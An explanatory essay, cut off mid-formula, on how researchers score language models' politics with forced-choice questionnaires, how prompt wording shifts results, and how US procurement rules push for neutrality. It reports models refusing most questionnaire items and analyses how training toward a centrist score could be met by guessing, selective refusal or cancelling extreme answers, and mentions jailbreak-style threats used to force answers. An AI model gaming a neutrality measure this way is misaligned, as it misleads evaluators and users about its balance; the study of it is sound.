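# Tuning language models toward neutral scores on forced-choice political questionnaires

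## What is a centrist score, and who wants language models to have one?

A centrist score is a result near the midpoint of a political questionnaire's scale, whatever answers produced it. Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, learn from very large collections of text to write a response to whatever a person types. Since about the end of 2022, researchers have been giving these models political questionnaires written for people and plotting the results on the questionnaires' political maps. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that most of this work has found the models leaning liberal. The middle of the map is an obvious target for anyone who would prefer a neutral model.

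A forced-choice questionnaire gives the respondent a fixed set of statements and requires them to pick one of the listed answers for each. Researchers in this area often use the Political Compass Test, which the political journalist Wayne Brittenden put online in December 2000.

### The Political Compass Test

The test has 62 statements, each a single sentence. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, count 18 on personal social values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, 7 on the respondent's country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion. Two of the statements are "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". For each statement the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

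The website turns the 62 answers into two numbers, one on an economic axis from left to right and one on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each number is a weighted sum, which in outline looks like this:

economic score = w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the first statement, and w₁(a₁) is the number of points this answer adds to or subtracts from the economic score. A different set of weights gives the social score. Both scores run from −10 to +10, with left and libertarian scores negative. The weights are not public, as Kamal and colleagues point out, so researchers submit answers to the site's server and get the two scores back.

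No single answer is neutral, so a respondent reaches the midpoint only when answers that pull one way cancel answers that pull the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the statement about free markets and another from the test, "The rich are too highly taxed", carried equal weight on the economic axis. Someone who strongly agrees with one and strongly disagrees with the other would get the same economic score as someone who merely agrees with one and disagrees with the other. There are 4⁶² possible answer sheets, roughly 2 × 10³⁷, and a great many of them must share a score near the middle.

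Researchers also use 8 Values (which gives four scores instead of two), voting advice questionnaires that match voters with parties at election time, and survey items from the polling organisation Pew Research Center. When people complained that its political typology quiz offers only two extremes, Pew explained that it makes them choose to learn how a person's values on different political matters relate to each other. That reason depends on the respondent's values relating to each other in some stable way, which is much less certain for a language model than for a person.

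Critics of the Political Compass Test find it biased or say that it lacks a basis in theory. Röttger and colleagues think that many of the alternatives have a weaker basis. They note, for example, that one is hosted on a website that also offers a quiz about which Greek god the visitor most resembles.

### Giving the test to a model

A researcher usually gives the model one statement at a time. Röttger and colleagues build each prompt from up to four parts: a question ("What is your opinion on the following proposition"), the statement, in most versions the numbered answers from the website, and sometimes an instruction to choose. Their mildest instruction is "Only answer with the label". A firmer one adds that the model has to pick one of the four options. In the firmest, the user claims they will lose their job, and then also their grandmother, unless the model picks one. These threats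 imitate jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier papers that used the test on language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force a choice, often without reporting the exact wording.

To classify the answers, Röttger and colleagues wrote a small program that searches each response for the answer labels. A response that mentions exactly one label, such as "3) Agree", counts as valid. A response that begins "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" counts as invalid, as does one that stays neutral, even if it gives sensible reasons. They also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, so that the same prompt should yield the same answer each time. Eight of the twelve earlier papers did not report such settings.

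Models often give invalid answers when they aren't forced to choose, which leaves the questionnaire incomplete. Kamal and colleagues discarded the whole test if a model could not answer some of the statements, which eliminated 187 of a planned 2,880 tests. Röttger and colleagues calculated map positions only for the two models that gave the most valid answers. Feng and colleagues (2023) and Thapa and colleagues (2023) instead let models write more freely and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to mark each response as agreement or disagreement. Because the classifier had only those two categories, it had to assign one of them even to a response that argued both sides.

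A published score therefore depends on the prompt, the instruction to choose and the rule for invalid answers, as well as on the model. The same model may get a different score if any of those three changes.

### How a developer can move a score

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Alignment training then shapes how the model responds, for example by using human preferences between responses. Both stages adjust the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine what it writes.

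Fine-tuning on examples is the most direct method. The developer collects prompts paired with the desired responses and adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. To change a model's Political Compass Test score, a developer could train it on the test's own statements paired with the desired answers. They could also train it on political essays or even-handed replies to open questions and hope that the effect carries over to the test.

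Training against a reward requires no ready-made responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and each one gets a grade from a person, a program or a judge model, which is a second language model used for grading. The training procedure then makes the highly graded responses more probable and the poorly graded ones less so. The grade can be anything that a developer is able to compute, including a questionnaire result:

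reward = −√(economic score² + social score²)

This quantity is the negative of the model's distance from the centre of the map. Its maximum is zero, when the model is exactly at the centre, and it does not show how the model got there.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before a conversation, such as a line telling the model to offer no personal opinion on contested political questions. Rewriting it takes minutes and requires no training, because it does not change the model's parameters.

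Fine-tuning can also shift a model's scores unintentionally. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models for four ordinary tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, using one political and one non-political dataset for each task. Mistral's scores on both axes shifted significantly for every task with both kinds of data. Falcon's economic score shifted less often, for one of the four tasks with the non-political data and two with the political data. Across the four models, the political content of the data made no systematic difference. The models were small and compressed, and the experiment varied little about the training except the data, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently. Still, a change in score after training is weak evidence on its own that the training changed anything political.

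A neutrality target is any measure of political neutrality that a developer trains, prompts or selects a model to satisfy. Every such target is exposed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, but schools are a more familiar example. Exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until teachers' pay depends on them and lessons turn into exam practice.

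People discussing political questionnaires often disagree about which property of a model is at issue. A centrist score describes the answers a model picks from a fixed list. A model declines to take sides when, for example, a user asks whether the rich pay too much tax and it replies that it has no opinion, or sets out only what each camp believes. Substantive balance means giving opposing views equally informed, useful and fairly worded treatment, so that a user who wants an essay in favour of higher taxes and a user who wants one against them both get a good essay.

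A model can easily have one of these without the others. If it declines to take sides on all 62 statements, it gets no score rather than a centrist one, because it has given no valid answers. A model with excellent substantive balance might still choose mostly left-wing options when a researcher forces it to choose. A model whose strong answers happen to cancel out will score at the midpoint even if it writes far better essays for one party than for the other.

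### Who asks for neutrality

Much of the research starts from the worry that, with millions of people using these models, a slant could affect a society almost unnoticed. Some pressure comes from inside the industry. Elon Musk, for example, promised to move Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, closer to political neutrality. The United States government has also made a demand, and its demand has legal force.

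On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It applies to what federal agencies buy, not to the private market. Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them.

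Much of this definition concerns intent and openness, which a position on the map cannot show. The order allows a vendor to meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and it directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to avoid being too prescriptive. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays for taking the system out of service.

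The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed with its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a document summarizing the model, system or data, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Depending on the planned use, they may also request system prompts, details of content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. One example OMB gives of such an evaluation is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which presumably means giving the model matched requests from opposing political sides and comparing how it treats each.

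Neither the order nor the guidance names the Political Compass Test or any other questionnaire, or sets a score that a model must reach. The one example OMB gives is a different kind of test, closer to measuring substantive balance than political position.

Both documents still applied in the autumn of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless OMB decides otherwise. A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 told acquisition staff that compliance with the order and the guidance is mandatory and supplied contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice of a potentially noncompliant output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements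 for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A bill to write the order into law was introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2025, and AIP's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government Act of 2025* (2025) lists no further action.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, has softened its wording. On 28 September 2026 it issued a contract clause that applies to new solicitations from 19 October, though formal rulemaking remains a separate process, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause drops the June draft's ban on embedding partisan judgments and most of its references to "unbiased AI principles", according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually. But the government keeps the right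 to run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Will mentions no particular test. An official who needs a number might well use a forced-choice questionnaire because it is inexpensive and simple to automate, though the reported wording doesn't require one.

In March, Hickok (2026) objected that OMB's guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. Goodhart's law somewhat strengthens that objection, since a vendor that chooses its own measure can also train toward it. In August, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three other groups told the GSA that the neutrality provision in its June draft was technically infeasible, poorly defined and vulnerable to political misuse.

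It is unclear whether any laboratory has disclosed training a model on a questionnaire score. Federal buyers might not find out about such training. They must request summary documents, which often outline the training process and list benchmark results, but a developer can write that outline without saying what the training rewarded, and each agency decides whether to ask for more.

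## How much do a model's answers change when it is no longer forced to choose?

A model's answers change a great deal when it is no longer forced to choose, and on many statements it switches sides. Röttger and colleagues showed this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by taking the Political Compass Test as most researchers had used it and loosening its constraints one at a time. They tested ten models in January 2024, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, which newer models have since replaced. Studies of models from 2025 and 2026 still find that answers depend heavily on the format, although some of the strongest recent models answer more consistently.

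### Taking away the instruction to choose

In their first experiment, Röttger and colleagues kept the four listed answers but did not tell the models to pick one. Every model gave many invalid answers. Three of the four GPT models and Zephyr, a small open model built from Mistral, gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. An early Mistral model gave the most valid answers, responding validly to 75.8% of the statements.

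Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers, ten from each model, and found only 6 refusals. Ninety-five contained a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion, typically a phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Sixty-three also gave arguments for both sides, and 22 gave arguments for one side. The researchers did not grade the arguments, so some of the 63 may have been hedging and others useful summaries of a debate. All 100 count as missing answers on the Political Compass Test.

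Some earlier researchers thought that forcing a model to choose would reveal what it otherwise conceals. Ghafouri and colleagues (2023), for example, wrote that it gives the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Röttger and colleagues disagree, arguing that if a model takes a side only when forced to, nobody should draw conclusions about the model from that choice. I think this is right for ordinary use, since users rarely present a model with four options. A forced choice could still be useful if it predicted something that users do encounter, such as a slant in an essay.

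Forcing a choice also works better on some models than on others. The two GPT-4 versions gave almost no valid answers under any of Röttger and colleagues' four instructions, while the GPT-3.5 versions gave at least 80.6% valid answers. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers under the plain instructions but stopped answering when the user claimed someone would suffer. The early Mistral model gave 100% valid answers under all four. A comparison of forced scores therefore covers only the models that comply, and an instruction that works for one model may stop another from answering.

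Refusals remain a problem with recent models. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 72 models Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice questionnaire with 75 policy questions and four possible answers to each, from "yes" to "no". The system prompt told the models to reply with only one of the four answers. Four models still refused more than a quarter of the questions, and Barmettler excluded them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the most, at 83.6%.

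Barmettler also asked models how they would vote in real Swiss referendums. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these questions when the prompt contained only a short German summary of the proposal, but only 13% when it contained the full official booklet. The political subject was the same both times, so it cannot explain the refusals on its own.

For the models that stayed in the Smartvote analysis, Barmettler filled each missing answer with 50, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100. The models' distance from the average member of parliament changed little when he tried other values. But Gemini 3.1 Pro left more than four fifths of the questions unanswered, and the same rule would have scored all of those as exactly centrist. A scoring rule that counts refusals as neutral can therefore give a centrist score to a model that has answered almost no questions.

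Another way to stop forcing a model to choose is to add neutral answers to the list. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 models, but asked about 16 general values, such as truthfulness and privacy, rather than politics. Each question named two values and asked which should take priority when they conflict. When the list also included "equal" and "depends", the models chose one of those two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

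Mahajan and colleagues then checked whether the models' stated priorities matched their choices in 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They ranked the 16 values once from the abstract questions and once from the dilemmas, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when they forced a choice in both parts. It rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking, probably because some forced picks reflect firm priorities while others are nearly arbitrary and add noise.

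The improvement disappeared when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers. Many models then made so few decisive choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A model may also pick a neutral option just because it is safe, so a high rate of "depends" does not prove indifference. Still, if the same is true of political questionnaires, much of a forced score comes from choices the model would not otherwise have made.

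### Changing the wording

To test the effect of wording, Röttger and colleagues again forced a choice and varied only the opening question, using ten wordings with the same meaning. They tested one version each of GPT-3.5 and Mistral. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9), with the economic score first, when asked how it "perceives" each statement, and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. For both models, the two most distant results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were when the test's website placed them in 2020.

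This matters for anyone who uses distance from the centre as a target. The distances for GPT-3.5 are:

"perceives": √(1.5² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.4

"state your opinion": √(3.2² + 4.4²) ≈ 5.4

A developer could therefore change only the question and report that the model had moved more than halfway to the centre. There is no obvious way to correct for this, because the same wording can affect models differently. Compared with a question about the model's "perspective", the wording with "perceives" gave GPT-3.5 a more moderate economic score but moved Mistral's from −3.6 to −6.0.

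Small changes in wording also reversed individual answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It reversed its answer in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people's survey answers also shift with wording, but they consider these models' instability much more extreme. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten wordings.

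Barmettler's referendum experiment is a more recent test of stability. It can compare answers across languages because the Swiss government publishes its booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals, and Mistral Large on only 50.0%. Mistral Large answered yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although the Romansh figure is unreliable because the model refused 42% of the questions in that language. Some current models are evidently much more consistent across languages than others, at least when they answer yes or no.

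Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), whom Barmettler cites, defend questionnaires on this point. They found that the identity of the model explained over 90% of the variation in results and the phrasing less than 2%. If that holds generally, questionnaires can rank models fairly reliably from left to right. A centrist score, however, depends on where a model stands relative to a fixed midpoint. If a change in format moves every model in the same direction, a model that scored as centrist will no longer do so, even though the ranking stays the same.

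### Letting the model write

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the list of answers. They used ten prompts to ask GPT-3.5 and Mistral for a blog post, an opinion piece or some other text expressing an opinion on each statement. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Among the texts that human readers also classified, GPT-4's labels matched theirs for 99% of the Mistral texts and all of the GPT-3.5 texts.

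GPT-3.5 reversed its position on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23. In every case, the model agreed under most wordings when it chose from the list but disagreed in most of the texts it wrote. A purely political shift is unlikely to produce reversals in only this direction, because the statements do not all lean the same way. The models were probably inclined to agree when they picked from a list, to disagree when they wrote an opinion piece, or both.

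Of the reversals that affected the economic score, about two thirds for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Mistral went from left to right. Of those that affected the social score, 84.6% for GPT-3.5 and 69.2% for Mistral went from authoritarian to libertarian. Both models therefore looked more left-wing on economics, and less libertarian on social questions, when they chose from listed answers than when they wrote their own.

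This experiment isolates the effect of the answer list. Its prompts still told the models to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing", so it does not show what they would have written if allowed to stay neutral. More recent studies come closer to testing that.

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and had them answer in free text of no more than 30 words. Researchers had designed the questions to cover heated issues, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Journalists then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude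 Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most of the Smartvote questions, yet it came out as the most balanced model here. These results are compatible because a model that tends to present both sides can do so in 30 words, but not when it may reply only with one of four labels.

The word limit probably made the other models look more one-sided than they usually are. The Post's system prompt also asked for ninth-grade language and told models not to use the first person or give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and then removed its restrictions in stages. The final stage dropped questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

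| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same instructions, repeated | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

None of the Post's instructions mentioned politics, yet removing them cut GPT-5.5's one-sided answers by more than half. The last row shows the effect of changing the questions, not the format. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one, a selection some readers will find too generous. Language models did most of the grading, although one of them agreed with the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases. The analysis is a forum post that nobody appears to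 have formally reviewed, but its main comparison is simple and the author published the code and data.

Counting sides is a crude measure of balance. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to offer an argument for military conquest, which counts as balance under the Post's method. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that a model could mention both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy.

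*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used tasks much closer to what people ask chatbots to do. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, the researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and letters. They wrote a neutral, a supportive and an opposing version of each combination, and gave the resulting 24,717 prompts to each of six models. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con" or marked it as a refusal.

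The models refused 0.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same family as the one that refused most of Smartvote, refused 0.6%. When the prompt told the models to write for or against a proposal, they usually did. Comparing their responses to the two instructions resembles the paired-prompt evaluations some developers use to check for even treatment. A model that looks evasive on a questionnaire may therefore be willing to write about similar issues.

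The models differed widely on the neutral prompts. OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more than any other model. Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. OpenAI's model was the most neutral in the Swedish study, although the company's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided in the Washington Post's. The two may be different versions, and the studies used different languages and questions, but the contrast fits what happened when the LessWrong author removed the word limit.

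Grok's 50 supportive majorities do not show a lean to the left or the right, because supporting a proposal can be a left-wing or a right-wing position. The neutral prompts may also have encouraged support. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which reads like a request for a case in favour. If many of the others are worded the same way, a supportive text may only show that the model followed instructions. This would help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing text on any proposal.

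To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues gave each text a value from +2 for full support to −2 for full opposition and averaged the values for each proposal. On the introduction of a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 against:

(2×11 + 1×1 + 0×25 − 1×17 − 2×20) / 74 ≈ −0.46

The other models averaged +0.83. The researchers point out that an average near zero can come from mostly neutral texts or from supportive and opposing texts that cancel out. Free writing therefore does not remove the Political Compass Test's main ambiguity if a researcher then averages the scores.

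The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Even the raw ordering could mislead, because the parties' positions were coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote only neutral text would average 0 on every proposal, and so would be closest to whichever party most often gave the milder answers. It is therefore easy to read too much into the headline of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The researchers had also not finished checking the judge model's labels against human ones.

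### Is the left lean an artefact of forcing?

Critics suspect that the method of measurement produces some or all of the left lean in questionnaire results. This could happen, for example, if a model agrees too readily with the listed statements, because it would then score on whichever side they favour.

Hartmann and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this when they gave GPT-3.5 a version of the Political Compass Test with negated statements. Röttger and colleagues report that the model stayed in the left-libertarian quarter but looked substantially more centrist. Suppose that a score is the sum of a political lean L and an effect A of agreeing too readily. Negating every statement reverses A and leaves L alone:

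original score = L + A

negated score = L − A

The average of the two scores is L. If both scores are on the left and the negated one is nearer the centre, then L and A must both be on the left, and L must be larger. Real models are unlikely to fit this exactly, but the result suggests that GPT-3.5 had a real lean which the format exaggerated. In the open-ended experiment, GPT-3.5's economic positions mostly moved to the right, which also supports this interpretation.

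David Rozado, who was publishing questionnaire results for ChatGPT by December 2022, defends the finding that models lean left by arguing that many different instruments produce the same result. According to Barmettler's summary, Rozado's studies from 2023 to 2025 found a leftward position across 15 political orientation tests, 24 models and four kinds of measurement, though not necessarily on every test. If forced answers were only noise, the results of the 15 tests would scatter across the political spectrum.

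That is a good argument against noise, but a weaker one against a bias that the tests share. Nearly all the questionnaires offer fixed answers, and in one of his early studies Rozado added "please choose one of the following" to every prompt. If the format pushes models to the left, more questionnaires of the same kind will repeat the error. Rozado's 2025 study partly answers this objection by adding measures based on the models' free writing, which also lean left.

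Röttger's own later work supports him here. For *IssueBench*, Röttger et al. (2026) built 2.49 million writing prompts on 212 political issues from real users' requests and tested ten models. On a subset of the issues, all ten were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters'. The LessWrong author also found some lean after removing the Post's restrictions. Under stricter grading, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's responses were at least somewhat left of centre, although only 10.5% were solidly left. For Claude Opus 4.8, 81.1% were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left.

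Forced answers do not always lean left, which is another reason forcing cannot be the whole explanation. Barmettler's study mainly compares abstract questions with concrete ones, and the models had to choose in both cases. Eight leading models answered Smartvote and also voted yes or no on 48 real referendums held between 2021 and 2026. For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' positions from left to right with how often the model agreed with them. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote, so agreement fell steadily towards the right. On the referendums it was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party.

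Barmettler favors the explanation that the models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face a specific law with costs. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote, which looks like resistance to change of any kind. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that resists change will agree with them less.

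Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 97.9% of the referendums, and the models' training data probably included news coverage of many of them. Barmettler argues that remembering the results would not determine which party a model agrees with. This argument seems weak, because centre parties tend to be on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that recalled the results would tend to agree with those parties. Models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, but the two models for which Barmettler gives figures had only eight such votes each.

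The evidence supports Rozado on the direction of the lean, at least for many models and for American politics. The lean appears in free writing as well as on questionnaires, so forcing a choice is not its only cause. But the evidence favours Röttger and colleagues on the size of the lean. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from 80% to 34% without any change to the model or the questions, and a few words in the prompt more than doubled GPT-3.5's distance from the centre of the map.

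A developer who tunes a model toward a centrist score is correcting a lean measured on one questionnaire in one format. A correction that exactly cancels the lean there may be too large, too small or irrelevant when the model writes an essay. Among Barmettler's eight models, a model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right in the referendums. Eight models are too few to rule out a connection, but anyone who trains on the questionnaire is relying on there being one.

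## How can training for a centrist score succeed without producing balanced views?

Training for a centrist score rewards the result of a questionnaire, and a model can reach the same result with very different answers. A small invented test shows how. It has ten statements, and each answer counts −1 if it is left-wing and +1 if it is right-wing. The score is the average. A model with eight left-wing answers and two right-wing ones scores:

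(8 × (−1) + 2 × (+1)) / 10 = −0.6

The model can reach zero by reversing any three of its eight left-wing answers. There are 56 ways to choose those three, and none requires a moderate view. The model might score zero with answers that support abolishing private schools and banning all immigration.

If the model may also change its right-wing answers, 252 of the 1,024 possible answer sheets score zero. A model that answered every statement by coin toss would therefore score exactly zero about a quarter of the time, and within 0.2 of zero about two thirds of the time.

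### Other routes to the centre

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed the Political Compass Test's unpublished weights in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which makes it possible to calculate what such strategies would score on the real test. They submitted 372 random answer sheets to the website and fitted a formula to 322 of them. The formula predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. In the formula, 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about multinationals and monopolies, affects neither.

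According to this formula, someone who answers at random will average (0, 0) over many attempts. The formula is an approximation, so the true average may lie slightly off the centre, and a single attempt usually lands some way from it. Debevc and colleagues give the variance of a random score as 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, which makes the typical distance from the centre:

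√(3.91 + 1.54) ≈ 2.3

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave the test to 24 conversational models and found an average position of (−3.69, −4.19), about 5.6 points from the centre. If one of these models started guessing, it would probably appear much more centrist.

Repeating the test would not expose the guessing. Rozado gave each model every test ten times and averaged the results. Averaging is a sensible way to get a steadier estimate, but it makes a guessing model look even more centrist, because the average of ten random answer sheets typically lies only about 0.7 points from the centre.

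A model can also get a centrist score by giving the same answer to every statement, provided that agreement is left-wing on half of the statements and right-wing on the other half. The economic statements are split evenly, nine and nine, but the social statements are split 12 to 31. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks "strongly disagree" would score about (0.0, +4.36), which is centrist on economics and clearly authoritarian on social questions.

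The model can also reach a centrist score by refusing to answer some statements, if the researcher scores refusals as zero. On the invented test, it could refuse six of the eight statements it would have answered from the left, leaving two answers on each side. This would be harder to notice than refusing every statement, because the model would still appear willing to discuss politics.

### How studies record refusals

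Whether refusals can produce a centrist score depends on what the researcher does with them, and the main studies do quite different things.

| Study | What happens to a refusal | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | It counts as an invalid answer | Models with many refusals get no position |
| Kamal and colleagues | They discard the incomplete test | The test produces no score |
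| Barmettler | It becomes 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, unless the model refuses more than a quarter of the questions | The score moves toward the midpoint |
| Rozado | He asks again up to ten times, then leaves a blank or, on three tests, picks an answer at random | Usually the model's rarer, valid answer counts |
| Debevc and colleagues | It cannot appear, because they score only the four listed answers | The score hides the refusal |

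Rozado's retries matter most for models that often refuse. GPT-4 gave invalid responses 33% of the time, mostly statements that it had no political preferences. Its scores therefore reflect the choices it made when it did answer. Rozado substituted random answers for only 105 of the 96,240 questions put to the conversational models, so the substitutes had little influence on their scores.

In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues read the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer labels, without having it write anything, and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of beginning a refusal, a 2% chance of answering "agree" and a 1% chance of answering "disagree". After rescaling, it appears to have a 67% chance of agreeing. A developer who trained against this measure would not reward refusals, but would not find out that the model would normally refuse.

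### Models at the centre without a centrist position

There is good evidence that some models score near the centre because their answers have little to do with the statements. Rozado tested five base models, which have had no alignment training. On most tests they scored close to the centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by answering at random.

On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, even though the prompts encouraged the models to choose an answer. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match responses to the listed answers, and its labels agreed with his own for only 56% of sampled base model responses, compared with 93% for the conversational models. He calls the base model results inconclusive and thinks the models' central scores probably come from opposing answers that cancel out.

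A later study by Rozado, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), supports this interpretation. Base models again scored near the centre on three political questionnaires, but three other methods found a very mild lean to the left. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers may have added enough noise to the questionnaire scores to hide the lean.

Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings for each condition. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, had been through alignment training and stayed near the centre even when the prompt told it to take on a strongly left-wing or right-wing role.

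To find out why, they looked at individual answers using two measures:

- Extremeness is the share of statements on which the model's most probable answer is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".
- Directional agreement is the share of statements on which that answer points toward a chosen corner of the map. Without an assigned role, or with a centrist one, they used the left-libertarian corner, where earlier studies had placed most models.

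A model that ignored the statements would score 0.50 on both directional agreement and extremeness. Without a role, Gemma 3 1B also had a directional agreement of 0.50 on both axes, but its extremeness was about 0.79, meaning that nearly four fifths of its answers were strong ones. Its central score therefore came from strong answers in opposite directions cancelling out, rather than from moderate answers.

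Directional agreement rose with model size in both families, reaching 0.71 on the economic axis for the largest Gemma model and 0.67 for the largest Qwen model. A bigger model may therefore score farther from the centre partly because it responds to the statements more consistently, and not because its views are more extreme, which is the usual interpretation. The study covers only two families of four models each, so the pattern may not hold for others.

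The researchers also told the models to answer as a centrist. The largest Gemma model then gave far fewer strong answers:

| Gemma 3 27B | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness without a role | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Extremeness as a centrist | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Directional agreement without a role | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Directional agreement as a centrist | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The model's answers mostly stayed on the same side but became milder. This is better than guessing, because someone who leans slightly left on most questions may well be a moderate, although they are still not neutral.

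Sometimes a model can get a centrist score without being changed. The 24 conversational models Rozado tested leaned left on most of his 11 tests, but most of them scored as centrist on the Nolan Test. He had no explanation for the disagreement. A developer who chose the Nolan Test as a target might conclude that nothing needed correcting.

### What training selects

If several kinds of response earn the same reward, training produces some mixture of them. For one common training method, an exact formula gives that mixture. In this method, the developer rewards the responses they want but subtracts a penalty when the model's response probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty helps preserve abilities that the reward does not measure.

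Let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives response y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise:

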